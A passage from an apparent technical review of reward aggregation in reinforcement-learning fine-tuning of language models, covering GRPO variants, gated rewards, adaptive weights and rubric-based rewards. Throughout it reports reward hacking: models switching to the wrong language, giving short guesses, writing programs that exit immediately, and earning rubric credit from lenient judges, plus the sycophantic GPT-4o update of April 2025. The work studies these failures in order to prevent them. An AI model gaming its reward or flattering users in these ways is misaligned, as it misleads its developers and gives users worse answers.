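$$\hat A_i=\frac{A_i-\text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)}$$

The batch step keeps the advantages from growing with the number of components, and some runs failed to converge without it. Because it divides every prompt's advantages by the same number, a component with a small weight also has a small effect on prompts where it is the only one that varies.

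Standardizing within the group can amplify tiny differences that may be noise. If all eight responses are nearly equal on one component, those differences get as much influence as real differences on another component.

### Results with MO-GRPO and GDPO

Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Chinese on the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score. The readability score had a flaw that rewarded text in the wrong language. The table shows how often the trained model's output was not in Chinese and how often GPT-4o mini preferred that output to the starting model's. It gives both rates for training with the flawed score and for training after the researchers added a large penalty for other languages.

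| Method | Not Chinese, flawed score | Win rate | Not Chinese, with penalty | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.7% | 50% | 14.7% | 50% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 70.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

MO-GRPO prevented the exploit, but repairing the faulty component removed most of the difference between the methods. In English-to-Japanese translation, scaling each component by a fixed mean and standard deviation, measured beforehand, worked nearly as well as MO-GRPO. A sensible scale therefore seems to matter more than standardizing within each group.

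Balancing reward components doesn't always improve them. In a test that combined a reward model favouring long answers with a score for matching a reference length, MO-GRPO barely changed either score. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for conflicting goals. Their language tasks used only two components, always with equal weights, and only automatic evaluators.

*GDPO* reports moderate gains over GRPO. On tool calling with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and produced the correct output format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without standard deviation normalization reached 29.3% accuracy but never produced the correct format.

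On mathematics, the rewards were correctness and staying under 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO, but all three models still ended less accurate than they started, though accuracy rose on some easier benchmarks. They also wrote far fewer overlong answers. In a coding test with a third reward for running without errors, GDPO's pass rates were similar to GRPO's, and its programs had fewer bugs.

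### Shared errors and easy goals

Clipping, the log-sigmoid and standardizing within a group never reverse a component's ranking of two responses to the same prompt. If every component scores a bad response above a good one, the sum of the transformed scores will too, unless clipping produces a tie. Shared errors also break the independence assumption behind the logical "and". If three identical reward models each give a response a 90% chance of being good, multiplying those probabilities gives 73%, although the three models together provide no more information than one.

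A separate problem is that an easy goal can dominate even after capping or rescaling. A pass-or-fail component has only two values, so capping or transforming it amounts to choosing a weight. Suppose one of eight responses is correct but long, and the other seven are brief but wrong. With equal weights, all eight get an advantage of zero, whether GRPO sums first or MO-GRPO standardizes each component first. On harder problems with no correct response, only brevity raises a response's advantage. Training can therefore move steadily towards brief answers.

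In *GDPO*'s mathematics runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both algorithms, while correctness fell at first. Li and colleagues report tests in which MO-GRPO ended up optimizing only the easier reward. Putting all rewards on the same scale doesn't prevent domination either. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the equally weighted sum of accuracy, format and length scores, each between 0 and 1. Within five steps the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined increase in format and length was 132% of the increase in the total.

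Making one reward depend on another did help in *GDPO*'s experiments. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy under GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above its level before training. The share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, but stayed far below the original 85.6%.

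## When the components are different goals, which one does training favour?

Training on several goals at once tends to favour the goal that is easiest to satisfy, even if every score is accurate and none can exceed 1. For example, a model rewarded for both brevity and correctness can always write a short answer, but it gets a correct answer only if it solves the problem. It therefore receives the reward for brevity more reliably than the reward for correctness.

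### A model with a shortcut

Li and colleagues analyse a simple case with a primary reward, such as correctness, and an extra reward, such as brevity. Each is either 0 or 1. For a single prompt, the policy chooses among three actions. A shortcut, such as a quick guess, always earns the extra reward. An attempt, such as working the problem out, may earn the primary reward. The third action earns nothing.

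| Action | Both rewards | Primary only | Extra only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | $\eta$ | 0 | $1-\eta$ | 0 |
| Attempt | $\eta$ | $(1-\eta)\rho$ | 0 | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |
| Third action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The number $\eta$ measures how compatible the two goals are, and $\rho$ measures how often an attempt succeeds when it doesn't earn both rewards. Suppose the aggregation rule $f$ is symmetric, meaning that it treats the two rewards alike. The shortcut's expected combined reward then exceeds the attempt's by

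$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big[f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big]$$

With $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.9$, the attempt is correct 91% of the time and the shortcut is correct 10% of the time. But under a plain sum the shortcut earns more on average, 1.10 compared with 1.01, because it always earns something and 9% of attempts earn nothing.

Li and colleagues prove that under GRPO the shortcut's probability then goes to one, even if the policy starts out strongly favouring the attempt. Besides symmetry, the theorem requires that $f$ never falls when a component rises, that earning one reward scores higher than earning none, and that $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1.

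The proof pairs the outcomes of the shortcut with those of the attempt. In a fraction $\eta$ of cases, both actions earn both rewards. In the rest, the shortcut earns exactly one reward, and the attempt earns one with probability $\rho$ and otherwise none. A symmetric rule gives the same score for either single reward, so the shortcut never scores lower than the attempt and sometimes scores higher. A response's GRPO advantage rises with its own reward, so the shortcut also has the higher expected advantage, whatever the current policy. The third action's probability vanishes first. Advantages average to zero, so once only two actions remain, the shortcut's expected advantage is positive and the attempt's is negative.

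The takeover can be slow and hard to predict from early training. An action's probability changes in proportion to how often the policy samples it, so an attempt that starts out common can gain probability at first. In one calculation, the policy started with a 45% chance of an attempt and a 5% chance of a shortcut. Attempts became more common before shortcuts overtook them, and shortcuts took about 10,000 updates to reach 99%.

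The theorem describes the average update, without sampling noise, clipping or a KL penalty. It also holds $\rho$ fixed, whereas a real model gets better at the hard task as it trains. If $\rho$ reached 1, the shortcut would lose its advantage, and training would favour whichever action was already more common. The outcome of real training may therefore depend on whether the model learns the hard task before it settles on the shortcut. The theorem extends to Dr. GRPO but not to MO-GRPO, which standardizes each component separately. In the same theoretical setup, MO-GRPO can keep the model attempting the hard task if the two goals are compatible enough.

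Whether convergence to the shortcut is a failure depends on what the developer wants. If the developer values the two rewards equally, the shortcut is the better action. If the true reward weights the primary goal by $w_P$ and the extra goal by $w_A$, the attempt is better whenever $\rho\,w_P>w_A$. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in the example, the attempt is worth 0.83 and the shortcut 0.19.

### Gating the extra reward

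Since symmetry causes the trouble in this model, Li and colleagues propose an asymmetric rule, trust-anchored gating. It pays the extra reward $R_A$ only if the response also earns the primary reward $R_P$:

$$f(R_P,R_A)=R_P\;\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\lambda=1$, the value Li and colleagues use in their main experiments, a wrong answer scores 0 at any length, a long correct answer scores 0.5 and a short correct answer scores 1. In the example, the attempt now scores 0.505 on average and the shortcut scores 0.1. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO converges to the attempt for every positive $\lambda$ if $\rho$ is above 0 and $\eta$ is below 1.

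The gate must depend on the right reward. Developers often know which one that is, but Li and colleagues also offer a test. They briefly train a separate copy of the model on each reward alone, then choose the reward whose copy has moved least from the starting model, measured by KL divergence per generated token. They reason that an exploitable reward leads the model to behave in ways it almost never did before. With Qwen3-1.7B, training on brevity moved the model by 3.47 nats per token, and training on correctness moved it by 0.29. The test selected correctness in every setting they tried.

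The result depends on dividing divergence by length. A nine-token answer at 3.47 nats per token adds up to about 31 nats, while a 300-token solution at 0.29 adds up to about 87, so using total divergence could reverse the result. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that small drift doesn't guarantee that a reward matches what the developer wants.

### Brevity, negative answers and fast programs

In the main experiments, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 500 steps on hard mathematics problems, with responses limited to 512 tokens and no KL penalty. In one setting, the extra reward went to responses under 200 tokens. In another, the extra reward went to negative final answers, which are correct for only about 5% of the problems, so this reward resembles a flaw in a grader more than a real goal. The table gives pass@4, the chance that at least one of four responses is correct.

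| Reward used in training | pass@4 (brevity) | Mean length in tokens | Correct and short | pass@4 (negative) | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| Sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% | 0.041 | 100% |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 extra | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% | 0.051 | 76.1% |
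| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 20.2% | 0.021 | 100% |
| Gated | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% | 0.632 | 4.1% |

When trained on correctness plus brevity, the model stopped reasoning and wrote only a final answer. A single response was right 20.7% of the time, and at least one of four was right 22.0% of the time, so the model was mostly repeating the same guess. Gating cut the average length by 44% compared with training on correctness alone and kept most of the accuracy, with a single response right 43.8% of the time, against 50.3% for correctness alone.

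The collapsed model scored higher on the summed reward than the gated model did. All of its responses were short and 20.7% were correct, for a total of 1.207. The gated model's responses were short 70.5% of the time and correct 43.8% of the time, for a total of 1.143. A better optimizer would therefore not have prevented the collapse.

The shares of the gain would have given little warning either. Brevity supplied 86% of the rise in the sum and correctness 14%, so both components improved on the starting model. Only the comparison with the correctness-only run shows how much accuracy the brevity reward cost. (The starting model's accuracy was so low probably in part because many of its responses ran into the 512-token limit.)

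The same thing happened with programs. Li and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B for passing every test, plus a bonus for running in under 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs can do. Training on correctness alone gave a pass@4 of 0.593, summing the rewards gave 0.350, and gating gave 0.595. When the bonus instead required finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program managed, the sum fell to 0.108, with most programs exiting immediately, while gating reached 0.585. There were only 185 test problems, so small differences in pass@4 mean little. Gating also made the programs somewhat faster under the 60-millisecond bonus, averaging 434 milliseconds instead of 486. In one example from the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the model trained with gating wrote a program that went through the data once, while the model trained on correctness alone wrote a slow nested loop.

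Not every model collapsed under a brevity reward. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the sum with a 128-token threshold, learned to reason within the limit and kept its accuracy between 55% and 62%. Gating did little better, at 63%, while correctness alone gave 77%. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters ended at 58% with the sum, 66% with gating and 71% with correctness alone. The negative-answer reward did more damage, and adding it to the sum ruined accuracy in all five Qwen and Llama models tested.

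One component can dominate even without an artificial bonus. Yuan and colleagues trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages, with one reward for a correct answer and another for good citations. In one example, the answer in the passages was "Rob Davies". The model cited the right document and wrote a fluent description of the Department of Trade and Industry, but never gave the name.

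### Why the minimum failed

With the brevity reward, training on the minimum of the two rewards led to the same outcome as training on their sum, even though the minimum gives no reward for a short wrong answer and so seems as safe as a gate. The theorem doesn't cover the minimum either, because it assumes that either reward alone earns something.

Unlike gating, the minimum also gives no reward for a long correct answer. As *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out, a reward for passing every check gives all partly successful responses the same score. At the start, only 0.3% of the model's responses were both correct and short, so if that rate were the same for every problem, about 2% of groups of eight would contain one. The model gains no reward by learning to solve problems at length, but it can learn to give short guesses that are right a fifth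 of the time. Gating gives half the reward for a long correct answer, so the model can learn to solve the problem before it learns to be brief.

The minimum fails differently from the sum. On held-out problems, the collapsed model earned an average minimum of 0.205, while the gated model would have earned 0.332. The minimum therefore ranks the two policies correctly, but training on it didn't find the better one.

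A constraint on length failed in a similar way. Li and colleagues raised the weight on brevity when fewer than half the responses were short and lowered it when more were. Once the model had switched to short answers, the weight fell to zero within about twenty steps, and the rest of the run rewarded only correctness. The model still finished with a pass@4 of 0.222, apparently because it had stopped producing the longer solutions that training would have needed to reinforce.

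A KL penalty didn't solve the problem at either coefficient tested. At 0.01 the sum collapsed as before, and at 1 the model hardly learned anything.

### Small weights

Giving the easy goal less weight did not reliably stop it from dominating in Li and colleagues' experiments. On Qwen3-1.7B with the negative-answer reward, they tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly all answers negative and an accuracy of 2% to 3%, compared with 31% with gating. On Qwen3-4B, a weight of 0.1 worked for negative answers, with a pass@4 of 0.616, but failed for brevity.

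A small weight can fail because GRPO's standardization restores the extra reward's full effect whenever no response in the group is correct. The safe weight therefore depends on how hard the problems are. Li and colleagues calculated it in the three-action model for goals that no response can satisfy together. If 90% of attempts succeed, any weight below that of the primary reward is safe. At 50%, the extra reward's weight must stay below 0.52 of the primary's if attempts are common at the start, and below 0.29 if shortcuts are. At 30%, the limit is 0.21 if attempts are common at the start, but if shortcuts are, even a weight of 0.001 fails. Training sets mix easy and hard problems, so a single weight may be safe for some problems and not others.

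The larger model may have been safer with a weight of 0.1 because it solved more of the problems. But 500 steps may also have been too few to see a collapse. The 30-billion-parameter model, trained on the plain sum with negative answers, matched the correctness-only run for most of training before its accuracy fell to 4.4%.

*OrderGrad* (2026) subtracts a length penalty of at most 0.2 from a correctness reward of 1, so that even the longest correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. GRPO training on this reward still led to collapsed outputs. The paper's alternative is to apply the penalty only to the longest responses in each group, which removed extremely long responses while largely preserving accuracy.

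In *GDPO*, lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by less than 1.5 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the length limit. When the length reward was conditional on a correct answer, lowering its weight had a steadier effect. Weights may thus be a good way to adjust a bonus once the model can no longer earn it with a wrong answer.

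### Weights that change during training

Yuan and colleagues adjust the weights as the scores change. In their equal-weight run described earlier, the combined reward rose while accuracy fell to 9%. By the end of that run, the format and length scores were almost perfect, so further pressure on them was useless, but the equal weights maintained it.

Their method, adaptive multi-reward projection, gives more weight to a component if its score is low, variable or not improving. Let $m_i$ be the running average of component $i$, $\bar m$ the average over all $K$ components, $s_i$ the component's standard deviation and $d_i$ the latest change in $m_i$. With the settings used for mathematics, and leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the weights are

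$$U_i=\text{softplus}\big(5(\bar m-m_i)\big)\Big(1+\frac{s_i}{m_i}\Big)\,\text{softplus}(-5d_i),\qquad w_i=\frac{K\,U_i}{\sum_j U_j}$$

where $\text{softplus}(z)=\log(1+e^z)$, a smooth version of "$z$ if positive, otherwise zero". Suppose accuracy averages 0.09, format and length average 0.94 each, all three behave like pass-or-fail scores, and none is changing. Accuracy then gets a weight of about 2.87 and the other two about 0.06 each. A short, well-formatted wrong answer would earn 0.13 instead of 2.

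The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy is the percentage of correct answers, and the other two columns are scores out of 100.

| Weights on accuracy, format and length | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Fixed at 1, 1, 1 | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed at 1.5, 0.75, 0.75 | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
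| Adaptive | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Adaptive weights raised accuracy by 23 points over equal weights, while fixed weights that favoured accuracy raised it by only about a third as much. But adaptive weights also lowered the scores on the other two goals by about 25 points each. The average across all three goals was therefore lower than with equal weights, 66.8 against 75.4, so the method is better only if accuracy matters most. Yuan and colleagues attribute the loss to hard problems, on which the model often reached the 3,000-token limit before it could finish its reasoning and close the required tags.

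The trade-off was milder in other cases. With DeepSeek-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 15.9% to 18.6% and the format and length scores fell by less than a point. On questions with citations, Llama-3.1-8B improved on both goals, from 37.4 to 65.7 for correctness and from 81.0 to 85.4 for citations. When the three goals were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, whose scores tend to rise together, the average gain was about half a point.

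The choice of algorithm also mattered. With equal fixed weights, the same Qwen model reached an accuracy of 54.3% under PPO and 52.5% under GDPO. Much of the damage in the table is therefore specific to GRPO. Adaptive weights raised accuracy to 57.8% under PPO and 57.2% under GDPO.

The size of the gain is uncertain because each figure comes from a single run. Accuracy with adaptive weights ranged from 54.5% to 60.7% across the settings that Yuan and colleagues tried, and the headline result is the highest of these. Every setting beat equal weights, but two left the model slightly less accurate than before training.

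Other methods adapt the weights using different signals. *SAW* (2026) bases them on each component's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean). *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) found that adaptive weights consistently beat fixed ones, but gained little where the goals conflicted. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, shorter responses were less accurate whatever the weights, which agrees with what Li and colleagues saw in the same model.

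### Gating or adaptive weights?

Gating requires the designer to know which goal comes first. Adaptive weighting doesn't, but it assumes that the scores are on comparable scales and that a lagging component deserves more pressure. In the mathematics experiments, the lagging component happened to be the important one.

The negative-answer reward shows how this assumption could fail. Before training, Qwen3-4B gave a correct answer 4.8% of the time and a negative one 0.5% of the time. The adaptive formula would therefore at first give negative answers about three times the weight of correctness, which would speed up the exploit. The weights would later shift back towards correctness, but perhaps too late, since the constrained run never recovered. This is a calculation from the formula, as neither study tested the other's method. Yuan and colleagues warn that adaptive weighting can't distinguish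 valid rewards from invalid ones.

Gating can't correct a faulty primary reward either. A wrong answer that the correctness check accepts passes the gate and can receive the bonus. Gating can also remove useful information. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a tool-calling task with a gated format reward. A response can be accurate only if its format is valid, so the gated reward adds no information beyond whether the accuracy score is positive. It gives no credit to a model that has learned the format but still makes the wrong call, although learning the format may be a necessary step.

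The benefit of a gate may also depend on the training algorithm. In *GDPO*, gating the length reward under plain GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3%, still below the 55.4% it had before training. Accuracy didn't rise on any of the other four benchmarks. The plain sum had done much less damage in *GDPO* than in the experiments by Li and colleagues, probably because the limit was 4,000 tokens rather than 200, which is often too few to reason in.

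Li and colleagues used synthetic extra rewards, and their method assumes a single primary goal. They leave cases with several primary goals, or none, to future work. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, offers some practical evidence from a search agent whose extra rewards served a real purpose. Verma recommends making a multi-part reward depend on correctness once the model starts to exploit it, and refined this correctness gate over five versions of the agent. Dropping the extra rewards wasn't safe, because training on answer accuracy alone collapsed where training on the multi-part reward didn't, and the agent made excessive tool calls without the behaviour rewards.

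### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A general chatbot has no single check like a mathematics answer key, so its developers combine many signals. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

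OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believed the update's changes had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

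This account fits the pattern of an easy goal displacing a harder one, since agreeing with users is easier than being right, but it is far from proof. OpenAI called it an early assessment and said other changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, may also have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company published no reward weights, no component scores and no run without the feedback reward, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the gain came from user ratings. The ratings may also have contained errors, if users gave a thumbs-up to flattering answers that didn't help them.

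The tests before release had a related weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and judged it partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had added to the reward. The results looked good, as did those of most automated evaluations, but none of those evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

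When training GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward, according to company documentation quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, an online review of the model. The review warns that if training penalizes obvious flattery but still rewards its effects, the model may learn to flatter more subtly.

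## Does splitting quality into many rubric criteria prevent exploitation?

A rubric divides quality into many small criteria, so one extreme score can't decide the total. Models still exploit rubrics by collecting points on easy criteria and by writing answers that the judge wrongly credits. In medicine, training on rubrics has raised rubric scores while making the answers worse by other measures.

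### What one criterion can earn

Suppose a rubric has $m$ criteria with weights $w_i$, and the judge returns $s_i=1$ if the response meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The usual reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Negative weights mark behaviour to avoid, and developers often clip the result to between 0 and 1. One training example in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is a question from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs has a weight of 10, so it can add only 4.3% of the reward.

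Summing the criteria also lets a response make up for failing some by meeting others. If a response meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities, and raising $p_i by one percentage point adds the same amount however hard the increase is to achieve. In the car-accident rubric, stating that the pain followed an accident has a weight of 8, although the user has just said so. An answer that omits the warning signs can therefore recover most of the lost credit by repeating the question. The incentive resembles the one in the theorem on easy goals, but with about thirty goals instead of two.

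GRPO can push the model further towards easy criteria, because a criterion has no effect on the advantages if every response in the group gets the same verdict on it. A hard criterion that the model never meets therefore doesn't affect training, whatever its weight. When *RuACT* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, no response in the group met the criterion in 25% of cases, and every response did in another 36%.

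### One judge for every criterion

*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) argues that adding criteria makes the total score more reliable, because the judge's errors average out if they are independent across criteria. But usually a single model judges all the criteria, so its errors are correlated. By the earlier formula for the effective number of members, 30 criteria whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 reduce noise only as much as 4.4 independent ones.

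Judging each criterion in a separate call may reduce the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* uses separate calls for this reason. But the benefit may be small. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that separate calls changed agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 percentage points. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found no credible evidence that language models show a stronger halo effect than trained people, but did not settle the question.

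Judging criteria in separate calls also doesn't fix the judge's other errors. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes one called vacuous credit, where the judge accepts a generic statement although the criterion requires specific information or a specific action. A policy that learns to write such statements can raise its score on many criteria at once.

### Higher scores, worse medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on the weighted sum of medical criteria, then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

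During training, the 4B model's coverage score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Much of the fall came within the first 50 steps, when appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 in repeat runs. Qwen3-8B's appropriateness score fell from 62.5 to 29.5. The trained 4B model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case, one of which is that the response should not bury the referral in verbose text.

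The researchers then varied the training to look for other causes.

| Training of the 4B model | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria given three times the weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, KL coefficient 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| Weighted sum, KL coefficient 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 |

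Training made the answers about four times as long. Lowering the length limit shortened them by 42% but barely helped. A stronger KL penalty restored most of the appropriateness by keeping the model close to where it started, but it also removed most of the gain in coverage.

The data didn't cause the harm either. Fine-tuning the model to imitate responses released with the rubric dataset raised appropriateness to 66.3, with coverage about as high as that of the best rubric-trained model. Each imitated response was the best of six by rubric score, so mild selection on a rubric did no comparable harm. Imitation did make the model worse in other ways, including a drop of 5.7 points on a medical exam benchmark.

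DeepSeek-V4-Pro supplied the scores in the table. GPT-5.6-luna gave lower scores overall, but its scores for appropriateness also fell sharply, from 33.7 to 14.4. When the two evaluators compared medical answers without a rubric, they chose the untrained model's answer in 66% and 94% of the pairs with a clear winner.

Changing the evaluator doesn't test Doubao-mini, the judge that supplied the training reward. A related model, Doubao-lite, accepted 27.5% of the physician criteria that DeepSeek rejected in the model's answers before training, and about 45% after. The policy may have learned to exploit the Doubao models' leniency as well as the summed reward.

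### Testing a reward before training

A developer can look for such incentives without training a model. The same researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed, on a scale of 0 to 100. The grouped reward uses the original criteria but gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all its criteria. ProRubric, their proposed method, also rewrites each group.

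| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer could score higher after losing its key advice and naming one extra item. Grouping the criteria removed the reward for naming an item, but deleting the key advice still lowered the score only slightly under every rule. One likely reason is that a group scores zero once any of its criteria fails, so deleting advice from a group that has already failed doesn't lower the score further.

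### Criteria that must hold together

ProRubric sorts the criteria into two to five groups. A group scores 1 if the response meets every criterion in it and 0 otherwise. Each group's weight is the sum of its criteria's absolute weights, and the reward is the weighted average of the group scores. If compliance is independent across criteria, improving compliance with one criterion raises the expected reward in proportion to the probability that the response meets all the others in its group. For example, in a group of five equally weighted criteria, if the response meets each of the other four 90% of the time, meeting the fifth adds 66% of the group's weight on average. If it meets each of them only 30% of the time, meeting the fifth adds less than 1%. Under a plain sum, it would add 20% in both cases.

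A language model rewrites each group as a short paragraph, and the judge gives one verdict per paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, a condition that fails the whole group whatever else the answer contains. For the car-accident question, the emergency group fails if the answer doesn't recommend urgent medical evaluation.

That group has a weight of 59 out of 233, so an answer that fails it can still earn 75% of the reward. ProRubric doesn't let success on some criteria make up for failure on others in the same group, but it does let success in one group make up for failure in another.

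| Reward for the 4B model | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

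ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost under the weighted sum, leaving the score well below the untrained model's 54.1. Its answers were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's. Partial credit and a single overall score each worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit. Strict grouping is therefore not essential, and the gain seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately.

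### Writing, dialogue and science

The damage was much smaller outside medicine. In dialogue and writing, both evaluators preferred the model trained on the weighted sum when they judged without a rubric, almost unanimously for writing. In science, DeepSeek preferred the trained model in nearly all pairs with a clear winner, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of them.

The researchers also scored all four domains on general criteria, such as answering the main request first and leaving out unhelpful material. Training on the weighted sum lowered this appropriateness score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, the trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the two evaluators gave those qualities different relative weights.

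Part of the explanation may be what the criteria require. Naming an item without discussing it raised scores by 7.3 points in medicine but had no detectable effect in writing or science, where a typical criterion might require a derivation. Breadth is also sometimes the goal. On ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards covering a research question fully, the weighted sum scored 62.9, compared with 61.1 for ProRubric and 51.8 for the untrained model.

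### Credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet

A rubric score can also rise because the judge makes more mistakes. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics and compared the training judge with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 steps they looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. Let $N_i=1$ if criterion $i$ is newly credited, and $J_i=1$ if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is

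$$\frac{\sum_i w_i N_i J_i}{\sum_i w_i N_i}$$

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of training, most of the newly credited weight was for criteria that the whole panel thought the answer had failed. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise in medicine when trained with GPT-4o-mini.

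The panel can make mistakes, but its verdicts agreed with human experts' verdicts about as well as experts agree with one another on comparable benchmarks. The measure is also conservative because it requires all three members to reject a criterion.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted about 53,000 of the wrong credits by the kind of mistake:

- In 36.0% of cases the criterion had several parts, and the judge gave credit although the answer met only some of them.
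- In 34.6% the judge credited something the answer only implied or left out.
- In 29.4% the judge matched too loosely, for instance by accepting a related concept or a mention of the general topic.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. The judges had instructions to give credit only if every part of a criterion held. That is a concern for ProRubric, because each of its groups is in effect one criterion with many parts.

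A better judge did not fully prevent exploitation. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel models chose the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. Completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

### Missing criteria or a bad sum?

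Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics left out important ways to fail. They found that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depended on checking that claims were true or that something unwanted was absent. During training, the share of presence criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met in the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, presence criteria account for slightly more than 100% of the gain in rubric score, because the other group lowered the score slightly. As they acknowledge, this is a correlation, and they ran each configuration only once.

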